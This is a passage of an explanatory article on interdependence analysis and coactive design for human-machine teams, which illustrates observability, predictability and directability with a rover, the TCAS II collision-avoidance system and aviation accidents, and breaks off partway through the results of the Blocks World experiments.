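# Interdependence Analysis for Human-Machine Teams

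## What it means for a machine to be a team player

Interdependence analysis is a method for designing and judging systems in which people and machines do a job together. The designer goes through the job step by step and asks who could help whom, and whether each party can observe, predict and direct the other well enough for that help to happen. The method belongs to coactive design, an approach that Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues developed at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida and at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. Its terms come partly from research on cockpits and partly from research on conversation, and most have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

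The problem the method addresses is easiest to see in machines that do their own part well. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, recall that airliners' flight management systems, at their highest levels of automation, often left pilots wondering what the system was doing, why, and what it would do next. In another of their examples, ice forms on the wings and makes the lift uneven. The automation corrects properly for the imbalance until it reaches its limit, but nothing in the cockpit shows the correction. The crew may learn of the trouble only when the automation is close to that limit, and then they take over late and unprepared, and the change of control is rough. This general problem had played a part in several aviation incidents and accidents.

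The word "autonomous" covers two properties of a machine. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2010), the first paper on coactive design, separates self-sufficiency, the ability to do a task without help, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that cleans a room unaided is self-sufficient at that task. A Mars rover tightly controlled by engineers on Earth has little self-directedness, however capable it is. Neither property determines how well a machine works with somebody else, and the paper treats support for interdependence as a third dimension, independent of the other two.

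### Dividing a job and sharing a job

The older way to design for people and machines is to divide the work between them. Under supervisory control, a person assigns tasks to machines, monitors them and intervenes when something goes wrong. Levels of automation are scales that rank systems by how much of a task the machine does without the person. The best-known scale comes from a 1978 study of undersea robots by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, and runs from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. Researchers dispute whether such scales help designers at all.

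Suppose a computer lists some options and waits for a person to ask it to select one. A designer then lets it select without being asked. This barely changes a chart of who does what, but Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the person can no longer start the selection or see the alternatives. The belief that a machine can take over a human task without changing the rest of the work is called the substitution myth. Johnson, in the slides *Coactive Design*, takes the term from *How to make automated systems team players* (2002) by Christoffersen and Woods.

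Coactive design treats the job as joint activity, an idea it borrows from the psychologist Herbert Clark. In joint activity, what one party does depends, over a sustained series of actions, on what another does. Clark compared a musician playing a solo with the same musician playing a duet. The piece may be the same, but in the duet she has to listen for her partner, fit her timing to the other part and make her own intentions audible, none of which is in the score.

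*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Clark's account of conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. It sets two conditions for joint activity: the parties intend to work together, and their work is interdependent. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms fail the second condition. So do two researchers who work in parallel, each writing half of a paper, and then put the halves together.

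People who intend to work together take on duties to each other, and Klein and his co-authors call the mostly unspoken agreement to carry out these duties the Basic Compact. They give the example of two cars driving in convoy. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he will follow Alice. If the two have agreed on this, Alice drives more slowly than usual, avoids a short but complicated route, and has a duty to signal to Bob before she abandons the arrangement. If a third person set it up and Bob is unsure whether Alice agreed, he may see her turn into side streets, conclude that she is lost and stop following her, while she circles back to look for him.

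Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no automation of 2004, or on the horizon then, could fully enter into such an agreement. The most they imagined was an agent that takes part the way a young child or a novice does, literal-minded and poor at anticipating others. Some researchers object to calling any machine a "teammate". The more modest engineering question is which of the qualities that make people workable partners a designer can build into a machine.

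### From the cockpit to coactive design

The phrase "team player" predates coactive design. Research on aviation and critical care medicine had found the same patterns of trouble with automation, and *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* already stated the aim of making automation more of a team player. Christoffersen and Woods reduced this aim to two requirements. Users need to see what automated agents are doing and what they will do next (observability), and they need to be able to redirect the agents fluently when they see a reason to (directability). Contrary to the usual account of "human error", they argued that many of these systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate poorly.

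Two years later, the ten challenges expanded the list and made part of it mutual, so the machine also has to understand the people it works with. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) matches most of these challenges to one of its three criteria: observability, predictability and directability.

| Challenge (2004) | What the machine has to do | Criterion (2014) |
|---|---|---|
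| 1. Basic Compact | Take on the duties of joint work, and signal when it cannot do its part | Predictability |
| 2. Adequate models | Model what the others intend and do, including when they are in trouble | Predictability |
| 3. Predictability | Act as others can anticipate, and anticipate them | Predictability |
| 4. Directability | Accept redirection as conditions change | Directability |
| 5. Revealing status and intentions | Make its state, targets and coming actions obvious | Observability |
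| 6. Interpreting signals | Observe and interpret the signals of others | Observability |
| 7. Goal negotiation | Convey its goals and revise them with the others | Directability |
| 8. Collaboration | Treat plans as provisional and open to negotiation | All three |
| 9. Attention management | Direct attention to what matters without flooding people | Observability |
| 10. Cost control | Keep the effort of coordinating low | None directly |

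Coactive design developed between these two lists. The 2010 paper argued that designers should work out the interdependence in a job before deciding how to automate it, and the 2011 article argued against using levels of automation as a guide. The 2014 paper provided exact definitions and a procedure.

Johnson and colleagues give much credit to Terrence Fong's collaborative control of 2001. While finding its way over terrain, Fong's robot could ask a person whether the things ahead were rocks, or whether it could drive through. If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. It could use a person's help without depending on it, which was unusual in a field that mostly brought people in to rescue machines. In Fong's scheme, only the person gave help, and only with perceiving and deciding. Johnson and colleagues let people and robots help each other with any part of the work, including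 sensing and acting.

### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

The 2014 definitions begin with capacity, which is the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a party needs to do an activity competently alone. Their example is a robot that fetches a soda. It has to plan a path to the refrigerator, get there without hitting anything, open the door and pick up a can. It must also have stored, or be able to find out, that the refrigerator contains soda, where the refrigerator and the robot itself are, and what the right can looks like. It needs enough time and energy too, so a robot with all these skills still lacks the capacity if its battery is nearly flat, or if its owner wants the soda within 30 seconds and its top speed is too low.

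Dependence exists when a party lacks some capacity that an activity requires in a given context, and independence when it has what the activity requires. The soda robot can therefore be independent in the morning and dependent by the afternoon with no change to its design. Dependence in this sense involves nobody else; it is a gap between a party and a job. (Read strictly, the definition makes capacity a list of what a job demands, while the paper mostly uses the word for what a party has. Little hangs on this, since dependence is the difference between the two.)

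Interdependence consists of the complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage required or optional dependencies in joint activity. Johnson and colleagues use a blind person and a guide dog to show the difference between a dependency and the relationship that manages it. The person cannot see, a dependency that exists from the start, and the remedy is a relationship with the dog. But the person then needs some way to control where the dog goes. This second dependency did not exist before the dog came, and it would vanish if the person no longer needed the dog's guidance. Remedies can cascade like this, each creating a need that calls for another. Something similar happened in the cockpit, where automation relieved pilots of some of the flying but gave them the new job of keeping track of the automation.

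The definition includes the word "complementary" to cover cases like a train. A cargo car depends on the engine for power, and the engine depends on the car to hold the cargo. The coupling has to fit at both ends, and both vehicles have to bear the load. They are interdependent only because they share a joint activity, moving cargo from one place to another. Without the cargo, the engine could drive off alone. The theory likewise doesn't cover a machine that does an entire job by itself.

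Hard interdependence is a relationship the work requires because one party lacks a needed capacity. Soft interdependence is an optional relationship that makes the work faster, more reliable or easier to recover. The 2010 paper illustrates the underlying dependencies with a robot that has to enter a room. If the room has one door, the robot has a hard dependence on it. If there are two, its dependence on each is soft, although it still needs one of them, which the example doesn't mention. Among people, soft interdependence is mostly small courtesies that neither party needs to finish the work, such as telling a colleague that one is running late, warning of a step, or mentioning that it has begun to rain.

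In 1967 the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence, according to whether the units of an organisation each contribute a part to the whole, feed their output to the next unit, or feed each other. This left little room for soft interdependence, such as a remark about the rain, which is not any unit's output. Johnson's group thinks that the handling of soft interdependence often separates great teams from good ones. They offer this as an observation from their own work, without measurements to support it. This part of the theory most needs testing, because soft support is also what a designer short of money will cut first.

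Any dependence, hard or soft, also requires somebody to keep track of it. A robot waiting for an elevator, for example, can watch the doors or wait for a light or a bell. Johnson and colleagues call this a monitoring dependency. It often places a demand on the monitored party too, which may need to make its workings visible.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and that bear on their work together. It lets them be brief. A relay runner who calls "stick" does not need to explain that the baton is coming and that the next runner should reach back for it. Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of continually testing, updating and repairing the parties' shared understanding, which they do not expect ever to be perfect. The parties also do not need to know all the same things. According to the 2014 paper, the relationships between them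 determine which knowledge is pertinent. If the robot may ask its owner to pick out the right can, their common ground should include the view into the refrigerator but not the wear on the robot's wheels.

### The three criteria

Observability means that each party can perceive and interpret the relevant aspects of the other's status and of its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. For example, the soda robot's owner can see that the robot stopped because it could not identify the can. The robot can also detect that its owner is heading for the same refrigerator door, so it can wait.

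Showing everything does not ensure that teammates can observe what they need to. Klein, Woods and colleagues describe an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander needed to know whether one of his staff had noticed it, but the display could not show him that, so he called to make sure. Adding more to the display would have made it harder to tell. Alarms with fixed thresholds have a related weakness. Because they do not adjust to the situation, they tend to go off too early and too often, or too late. A signal works only if the other party attends to it, perceives its content, understands it and acts on it.

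Predictability means that the parties can anticipate one another's actions well enough to plan around them. The owner knows that the robot will come back along the left side of the hall, and so carries a pan of hot water along the right. The robot's planning also accounts for where the owner is likely to walk. Designers can achieve this predictability through prior agreements, elaborate formal models, or a simple screen element that people learn to read in training. However, a machine that adapts to its operator may become harder to predict, which may make the operator reluctant to adapt to the machine.

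Roboticists distinguish predictability from legibility. When a robot arm reaches for one of two cups, its motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the target expects, probably a straight reach. The motion is legible if an observer who doesn't know the target can work it out early, perhaps because the arm swings wide of the other cup. The same movement need not do both. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge the distinction, which they take from Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, but for simplicity they put both under predictability. A designer who checks that combined requirement may therefore provide one and miss the other.

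Reliability is also different from predictability. A robot may bring the right can every time and still be hard to plan around, because it takes a new route each time and anywhere from one to ten minutes. If a robot always fails when the can's label faces the wall, it is unreliable, but its owner can predict the failure and turn the can.

Directability means that each party can influence the other's behaviour. It includes commands, task assignments, suggestions, guidance and warnings. For example, the owner can tell the robot to bring water instead, or the robot can warn the owner that the floor is wet, so that she walks around. The warning counts because information that changes what somebody does is a form of direction. The 2014 paper defined directability in terms of directing others, while a later definition by Johnson and Bradshaw refers to influencing them. The glossary of the National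 Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the later definition.

Full manual control is only one way to direct a machine, and for most purposes a poor one. The same glossary defines "granularity of control" as the degree of detail in which a person has to instruct a system. It ranges from manual control, through programming each parameter of a task or picking from a playbook of prepared but adaptable behaviours, to giving only a goal. At every level, the person needs to be able to redirect the machine when conditions change. Klein, Woods and colleagues point to policies as one means of doing this, meaning explicit limits on what a machine may do, which people can tighten or relax while it is running without changing its code.

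A machine can meet two of the criteria and fail the third. The soda robot could show its position, battery level and current step on its owner's phone, and always take the same route at the same speed. She could then observe and predict it very well. But if it accepted no instructions between setting off and returning, she could see on her phone that it was approaching a spill in the kitchen, know that it would drive straight through, and be unable to do anything about it. In the icing case, by contrast, the crew can take over at any time but have no way to see that they should.

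In practice the failures tend to occur together. Johnson and colleagues reread a 2007 field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, in which a science team worked remotely with a robot in the desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands, so they lacked the context to sort out problems. They were puzzled about why it had made certain decisions, and they had no authority over it in actions that only it could perform. The study did not use the vocabulary of coactive design, so the fit is some evidence that the three criteria identify real problems, though weaker evidence that they identify all of them. The same field research found that lack of transparency became the biggest problem as the robot's autonomy increased, which agrees with a claim in Johnson's slides that more competent machines need more sophisticated collaborative skills.

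### Enough support for a chosen relationship

Johnson and colleagues say explicitly that a designer should aim for enough observability, predictability and directability to support the particular relationships the designer has chosen, rather than as much as possible. Too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Signals, explanations and requests also take time and energy on both sides, which are the coordination costs described in the tenth challenge.

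If the soda robot's one weakness is telling similar cans apart, and the designer wants the owner to be able to help, the owner needs a picture of the shelf and some sign that the robot is unsure (observability). She also needs a rough idea of when it will ask and how long it will wait, and the robot needs a reasonable estimate of how soon she will answer (predictability). Her choice then has to reach the part of the software that selects the can (directability). A live map of the kitchen would not help her choose a can, but it would be necessary if the designer also wanted her to help with navigation, as would a route planner that accepts suggestions from outside. The general rule in the 2010 paper is that a person can give help only if the machine can take it, and vice versa.

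The requirements thus depend on an earlier choice of who will help whom, and with what. A job with dozens of steps and several parties has more possible relationships than anyone can keep in mind, so the 2014 paper lays them out in an interdependence analysis table.

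## How to analyse interdependence, shown on a rover and an aircraft

The coactive design method has three parts, which designers usually repeat. First, they identify the relationships that could help the work and what each would require. Next, they select and build mechanisms to meet those requirements. Then they check how each new mechanism affects the rest of the system. Johnson and colleagues give most of their guidance on the first part, in which designers use the interdependence analysis table.

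### Building the table

The designer begins with a breakdown of the work, a list of the people and machines who will do it, some knowledge of what each can do, and a description of the conditions they will face. The breakdown, which fills the leftmost columns, is an ordinary hierarchical task analysis that splits a job into subtasks and the subtasks into smaller ones. Johnson and colleagues ask for an appropriate level of detail, which doesn't tell a beginner when to stop splitting. A workable rule is to keep splitting a step as long as the party doing it would be good at one part and bad at another. "Drive to the far wall" is too coarse for a robot that steers well but misreads what it sees, because no single rating would fit the whole step.

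The next column lists the capacities that each step requires. Other forms of task analysis record what a person has to know or decide. Johnson and colleagues also list the sensing, perception and action that a step requires, since a teammate might be able to supply any of these. A step that needs several capacities takes up several rows.

The remaining columns set out the team alternatives. In each alternative, one party is the performer, who mainly does the step, and the others are supporters, who could help with it. The designer then makes another set of columns with a different party as performer. This is useful even when everybody already knows who will do the job. A person may have to take over from the robot, often at short notice, and a table with only the robot as performer has no cell for how the robot could help that person.

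Then come the ratings, for which the colours have these meanings:

| Colour | Performer's column: can this party do the step? | Supporter's column: what could this party's help do? |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes, alone | Make the step more efficient |
| Yellow | Yes, but not with full reliability | Make the step more reliable |
| Orange | In part, but not enough for the step | Supply something the step cannot do without |
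| Red | Not at all | Nothing, so the performer works alone |

If a load weighs more than the 50 pounds a robot can lift, the robot is orange as the performer, and a person who can take the rest of the weight is orange as the supporter. A robot that sometimes fails to recognise a coffee mug is yellow as the performer, and a person who could recognise it for the robot is yellow as the supporter. A robot is green as the supporter if it finds the shortest route much faster than a person who would have found it anyway. Red is a problem for a performer, but for a supporter it only means that this party has no help to offer.

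Once the ratings are done, the designer reads across each row. The interdependence is hard if the performer lacks a capacity that a supporter has. It is soft if the performer is unreliable and a supporter could make up for it, or if both can do the same thing. If the performer is yellow or orange and every supporter is red, nobody can help, so the designer has to improve the performer, add a team member or change the job.

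### A rover in front of an obstacle

Terrence Fong's collaborative control makes a good first exercise because only one step is in doubt. A robot sometimes meets something it cannot classify while driving. Fong, Thorpe and Baur, in *Collaboration, Dialogue, and Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of tall grass. The robot may stop in front of it or make a long detour, although a person could see from a picture that it was safe to drive on.

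Johnson and colleagues rate this robot as able to avoid obstacles but not fully reliable at judging whether an obstacle is passable. They rate the person as more reliable at that judgement. The other ratings below are illustrative and apply to a person who is somewhere else and sees only what the robot transmits.

| Step | Robot performs | Person supports | Person performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
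| Sense that something is ahead | Green | Red | Red | Orange |
| Judge whether it is passable | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Drive on or go round | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

The two halves differ most in the top row. A person who drives the robot from another room senses nothing without its camera, so the robot's help is indispensable there. The robot can also stop before a collision while she steers. When the robot drives, her help with steering is useful but not required. For example, she might know a shorter route.

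Suppose the designer decides to support one relationship, in which the robot performs the task and a person helps it judge obstacles. The robot has to show the person the obstacle so that she can judge it (observability). Her judgement has to change what the robot does next (directability). She also has to be able to count on the robot to ask before it proceeds, so that she doesn't have to watch it the whole time (predictability). A programmer can build to these requirements, but not to "the robot should be a good teammate".

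Fong met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a camera image of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. In an office test, his team put a cardboard cat in the robot's path. The robot detected an obstacle with its sonar, stopped, sent a picture and asked whether it could drive through. The person said yes, and the robot went on without delay. The evidence is limited, because Fong and colleagues report observations from three such scenarios rather than success rates. Johnson and colleagues use the case to illustrate the derivation. They judge Fong's solution sufficient and note that other designs could have met the same requirements, such as one that let the person draw a safe path on the picture.

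As with the guide dog, the remedy created new dependencies. The robot now needs someone who is available and can give a useful answer, and it has to keep itself safe while it waits. Each question has a priority and an expiry time. The software discards expired questions and presents the most urgent remaining one when the person indicates that she is free. When one operator ran two robots on a reconnaissance exercise, the same software determined which robot's question appeared first.

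The software also matches questions to people. Fong and colleagues gave each kind of user scores for accuracy and expertise: 30 and 30 for a novice, 50 and 100 for a scientist, and 100 and 100 for an expert. "Can I drive through?" requires at least 50 on both, so a novice does not qualify. Anyone can answer when the robot reports that its motors have stalled and asks for someone to come over. The designers set these scores in advance as assumptions, and the system did not revise them with experience.

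### The principles behind the procedure

The governing principle, taken from the title of an earlier paper by Johnson's group, is that interdependence must shape autonomy. The order of the steps follows from this. If Fong had finished the robot's navigation as a sealed unit and then added a screen, the robot could not have used the person's answer, because the judgement about passability would have been built into that unit. The robot could use the answer because Fong had modelled perceiving and deciding as separate processes, each of which somebody outside the robot could complete.

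Johnson and colleagues allow either side to help the other with any process. They therefore treat the two sides alike, even where their abilities are very unequal, which is why the columns are reversed. Help can also cross from one process to another, as when a new observation changes a plan.

The three criteria apply at the boundary between the parties, regardless of how each party works internally. A designer may build the robot as a cycle of sensing, planning and acting, and think of the person in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, but the person must still see the obstacle. Separating teamwork from taskwork in this way lets engineers replace the robot's vision software without reconsidering who helps whom, as long as the ratings stay the same.

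Another principle is to prefer, among mechanisms that give enough support, one that serves several relationships. A regular progress report, for example, shows a colleague both how far the robot has got and when it has finished. Where neither party is fully reliable, Johnson and colleagues often think it worth supporting both ways of doing the step, so that one party can try when the other fails. This takes more resources, and an analyst can't tell from the colours alone whether the second way justifies them.

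### Two aircraft on converging paths

Johnson, Vignati and Duran use aircraft collision avoidance as an example in *Understanding Human-Autonomy Teaming through Interdependence Analysis*, a 2018 NATO paper. This case is harder than the rover because the person is in the vehicle, can see the surroundings directly and may have only seconds to act.

The machine is the Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System, TCAS II. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, describes it as a last resort for when air traffic control and other safeguards have failed. TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, the radio units that also answer air traffic control's radar. It uses the replies to estimate how soon each aircraft will come closest, dividing its distance by its closing speed. For example, if an aircraft is 4 nautical miles away and closing at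 360 knots, it is 40 seconds away; at 720 knots, it is 20 seconds away. Because the alerts depend on time, a fast jet triggers them from further away than a light aircraft does.

Pilots receive two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory helps them find the other aircraft by eye and warns them to be ready. A resolution advisory gives the range of climb or descent rates that will avoid the other aircraft. If that aircraft has the same equipment, the two units coordinate by data link, so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

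EUROCONTROL's account of what each party does well and badly is enough to fill in a small table for an aircraft whose autopilot has no connection to TCAS:

| Step | Pilot performs | TCAS supports | TCAS performs | Pilot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the other aircraft | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow, but no input |
| Judge whether it is a threat | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow, but no input |
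| Choose a manoeuvre | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow, but no input |
| Fly the manoeuvre | Yellow | Yellow | Red | Orange |

Pilots may see the other aircraft too late or misjudge how it is moving. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. It also cannot move the controls, so the pilot is essential in the bottom row.

A workflow is one path down such a table, with a particular person, algorithm or display handling each step. *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity*, a short statement of the method, includes a table with viable workflows for a robot crossing rough ground. Four steps with two candidates each give 2⁴ = 16 possible paths, most of them undesirable. In the cockpit, one workflow has the pilot do everything herself. In another, TCAS detects the other aircraft and alerts her, and she then finds it and judges it by eye. In a third,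 TCAS detects, judges and chooses, and she flies.

The design lacks a useful path for passing the pilot's knowledge to TCAS. If she sees a glider without a transponder, she has the information that TCAS lacks, and TCAS has the better method of working out a climb or descent, but she cannot enter the sighting. She may also know that her own aircraft is about to level off, so that an apparent threat is not real. TCAS works independently of the navigation equipment and does not receive that information either. Her cells in the table are yellow because she has something to offer, and the note beside them records that the design cannot accept it. This doesn't mean that the input should be built. A pilot with half a minute to spare has more urgent tasks than entering a description of a glider, and a wrong entry could produce a wrong manoeuvre. The analysis lets the designer justify an omission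 that she might not otherwise have noticed.

Transponder failure is worse when the crew do not know that their own transponder has stopped working. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet, both with TCAS II, collided over Brazil at the same altitude, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. The Embraer's transponder had stopped operating without its crew knowing, which hid their aircraft from the Boeing's TCAS and put their own TCAS on standby. The missing requirement is that the crew can observe the equipment's status, which they need to do before they can rely on its help. ACAS Xa, the intended successor to TCAS II, has an alert for a transponder that drops into standby unexpectedly.

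### What aircraft carry now

TCAS II is still the standard equipment. In April 2025, EUROCONTROL put the number of aircraft with it at 25,000 or more. Europe has required version 7.1 since December 2015 on civil turbine aeroplanes above 5,700 kilograms or with more than 19 passenger seats, but many aircraft in the United States and elsewhere still use version 7.0. ACAS Xa replaces the fixed rules of TCAS with a table of precomputed actions, which its developers optimise using a statistical model of air traffic. European regulators approved it in March 2025, but EUROCONTROL could not then say when the first aircraft with it would fly. American regulators had also acted to permit it by January 2026, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance*.

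Neither system gives resolution advisories close to the ground. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. According to AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report*, the airliner's TCAS worked as designed but issued no resolution advisory because of the altitude limits, and the helicopter had no integrated traffic alerting. At that height the workflow in which TCAS selects the manoeuvre is unavailable, and the crew have only a traffic advisory to help them look for the other aircraft.

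Such an advisory is most useful if it tells the pilot where to look. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has therefore recommended to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that the spoken alert include the other aircraft's direction, relative altitude, distance and vertical movement. The NTSB's *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) gives an example: "Traffic, two o'clock, high, two miles, descending". This is the same observability requirement as the rover's, but here the machine has to report what it has detected so that the pilot can judge the situation.

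On 17 November 2026 committee leaders in Congress announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast. The requirement was not yet law, and AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* reported that the requirements for military aircraft were still under negotiation.

### How much a second lookout adds

The yellow cells in the top row suggest that pilot and TCAS should both keep watch. How much this gains depends on whether they miss the same aircraft. Take invented figures: of 1,000 aircraft on a collision course, the pilot fails to see 300 in time and TCAS fails to detect 50. If the failures are independent, the pilot misses the same share of TCAS's 50 as of all the others, and the number that both miss is

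1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30 = 15.

But perhaps the 50 are mostly small aircraft without transponders, which are also hard to see. If the pilot misses 60 per cent of these, both miss 30. If she misses every one, both miss 50, and her looking out has added nothing to what TCAS does alone. In general,

P(both miss) = P(TCAS misses) × P(pilot misses, given that TCAS misses).

Estimating the last factor takes evidence about the particular aircraft that the machine fails to detect, because the pilot's overall record of 300 misses in 1,000 does not determine it. Some causes of failure affect only one of the two. Cloud can hide an aircraft from the pilot without blocking the radio signals TCAS uses, and a dead transponder hides it only from TCAS. But a pilot used to good alerts may search less carefully when TCAS gives no alert, and then she will tend to miss the same aircraft it does.

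The figure of 15 also assumes that either lookout can start the avoidance. This holds in the cockpit because the pilot has the controls. If a machine were flying and could neither accept her sighting nor hand control to her, the figure would return to 50 however well she could see. A yellow cell therefore marks a potential gain, which the team achieves only with observability, predictability and directability.

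Extra lookouts also raise more false alarms. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision-avoidance prototypes that worked in staged encounters. But they would have given so many unnecessary alarms in ordinary airline traffic around busy airports that crews would have stopped believing them.

### What one change does to the rest

A mechanism that fixes a problem in one row of the table can create one in another, so Johnson and colleagues have the designer recheck the table after each change. They learned this in a DARPA contest, where playing back a recorded sequence of actions on their own robot left the operator no chance to check the robot's grip. Collision avoidance has a longer record of such side effects.

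Version 7.0 of TCAS II could order a pilot to reduce her rate of climb or descent with the words "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", but some pilots increased it instead. A EUROCONTROL project identified 15 of these opposite responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Version 7.1 changed the order to "Level off, level off". Levelling off is sometimes a stronger manoeuvre than the situation needs, but the designers accepted this because pilots understand the order and already know how to fly the manoeuvre, so they are more likely to carry it out.

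Another remedy is to let the machine fly the manoeuvre as well. According to SESAR's *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, a set of requirements from Europe's air traffic research programme, pilots' responses often do not exactly match those assumed in the TCAS logic, which reduces the safety benefit. The document's solution is to connect TCAS to the autopilot. Airbus has such a function for its A320, A330, A350 and A380 aircraft. The crew can leave the autopilot on and let it follow the advisory, or fly by hand with guidance on their instruments.

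With the connection in place, the machine's rating for flying the manoeuvre goes from red to roughly green, and the pilot's rating for support goes from orange to yellow. The FAA says in a draft circular that collision-avoidance equipment does not reduce the crew's responsibility for a safe flight. The crew therefore have to see that the autopilot is following the advisory, know what it will do if the advisory changes, and be able to disconnect it. These requirements did not exist when the pilot flew the manoeuvre herself. The connection also affects the other aircraft, because its advisory complements the first one and its crew are safer if the first aircraft moves as advised.

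A table can also leave out someone who matters. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend while their TCAS was ordering a climb. He did not know that TCAS had issued advisories. The Tupolev crew obeyed him, the crew of a Boeing followed their own TCAS advisory to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. A table with columns only for pilot and TCAS could not have shown this conflict. With a column for the controller, the designer would have had to ask how the controller learns of an advisory and which order a crew will follow when the two conflict.

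Version 7.1 deals with part of the problem. If two aircraft keep converging in altitude despite an advisory, it can reverse the order to the crew who are complying. It does so only if at least ten seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least four remain before the closest approach. A pilot needs time to respond to the original order and would have little chance to act on a reversal in the last moments. These limits are a small example of coactive design, though not called that, because the engineers fitted the algorithm to what the pilot can do with its output.

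### Subjective ratings, time and expertise

Two analysts may well give the same cell different colours. Johnson and colleagues set no threshold between green and yellow, and their definition of capacity includes the word "competently", which requires judgement. They also expect the choice of mechanisms to remain "more of an art than a science", and admit that a creative designer could have arrived at their own robot's features without the method. They claim only that the method gives designers a repeatable procedure and reasonable criteria for evaluating the result. They tie each rating to a moment in development. For example, a remote operator cannot see an object until somebody builds the video link, and then the rating changes, so an early mistake can be corrected later.

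For a design aid, this is a fair answer. If one engineer colours a cell green and another colours it yellow, they have found a disagreement about the machine while it is still easy to settle. The answer would be much weaker if somebody used the colours to compare two finished products or to certify one. Records help where they exist. For example, 15 wrong-way responses in two years are evidence against rating pilots green at following that order. The designer of a new robot has no such records, so her yellow may be little more than a suspicion. She can at least check whether the next colour up or down would change her decision, and test only the cells where it would.

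The method is also slow, and the work grows quickly with the size of the team. Because each party takes a turn as performer, two parties need four columns and five need twenty-five. For a job of 40 rows, that means rating 160 cells with two parties and 1,000 with five. Designers can drop alternatives that nobody would use, but this takes the kind of judgement that the table is meant to constrain.

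Johnson and colleagues reply that they left out many caveats to keep the method simple to follow, and that the analysis helps developers focus their effort where it is most likely to be useful. They say it saved development time on their contest robot, which they had nine months to prepare, because they could use it to identify which hard problems to leave to the operator. That is plausible, but they do not report how many hours the tables took, and they were not typical users because they had invented the method.

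The need for expertise is harder to address. Somebody has to know that the rover's weak point is interpreting obstacles rather than steering, and that pilots under pressure may obey the controller. The procedure ensures that designers rate every party they have listed, but it has no step for finding a party they forgot.

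## The Blocks World experiments on autonomy and team performance

Coactive design assumes that making a machine more autonomous can fail to improve its team's performance if the designers ignore how the team members depend on each other. Johnson's group tried to demonstrate this in Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which people and software agents fetch coloured blocks together. *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) reports one experiment in full. *RT4T* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper, describes that experiment again and adds a short account of a second.

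The game takes place on a map with nine rooms and a drop zone. The players have to bring blocks to the drop zone in a set order of colours. Each player moves an avatar, sees only the blocks in the room the avatar is in, and cannot see the other players. One competent player could finish the job alone, so most of the interdependence between players is soft, meaning optional.

### One agent, four degrees of autonomy

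In the first experiment, one person played with one agent, moving her own avatar and giving the agent commands. The agent searched for blocks as most human players did, by going to the nearest room it had not yet searched. It remembered everything it had seen and never made a mistake. Johnson and colleagues designed it this way so that excessive trust in the agent could not explain a bad result. They also limited each version of the agent to its highest-level commands, so that nobody could steer a capable agent step by step.

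| Treatment | What the person commands | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Finding a colour or delivering a colour | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieving the whole goal | Which room to search, which block to fetch, and when to search or deliver |

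In every treatment, the agent reported when it had completed an assigned task and told the person nothing else. Johnson and colleagues deliberately left out all other support for coordination. They predicted that the burden of managing the agent would fall from treatment 1 to treatment 4, while its opacity would rise. Opacity here means how hard it is to tell what the agent is doing and will do next. Because the lower burden would help the team but the greater opacity would hurt it, they expected performance to peak before treatment 4.

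The participants were 24 students at Delft, 17 men and 7 women, aged 19 to 39. They trained on a simplified version of the task until they were proficient, played once under each of the four treatments, and then ranked the treatments.

### Which results the statistics support

Johnson and colleagues analysed the rankings with the Friedman test. If the treatments did not differ, the average rank of each would be close to 2.5. The test statistic grows as the averages move away from 2.5, and here a statistic above 7.815 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

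| Measure | Result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Burden (ranked) | Fell as autonomy rose | 34.225, significant |
| Opacity (ranked) | Rose as autonomy rose | 49.700, significant |
| Preference (ranked) | Treatment 3 came out best | 22.150, significant |
| Time to finish | Average improved, then worsened | p = 0.20, not significant |
| Team judged to perform best | Treatment 3: 63%; treatment 4: 17% | None given |
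| Agent's idle time | Fell from treatment 1 to treatment 4 | None given |
| Both players holding the same colour | Almost only in treatment 4 | None given |
| Lost blocks | Ten in all: five in treatment 4, three in treatment 1 | None given |
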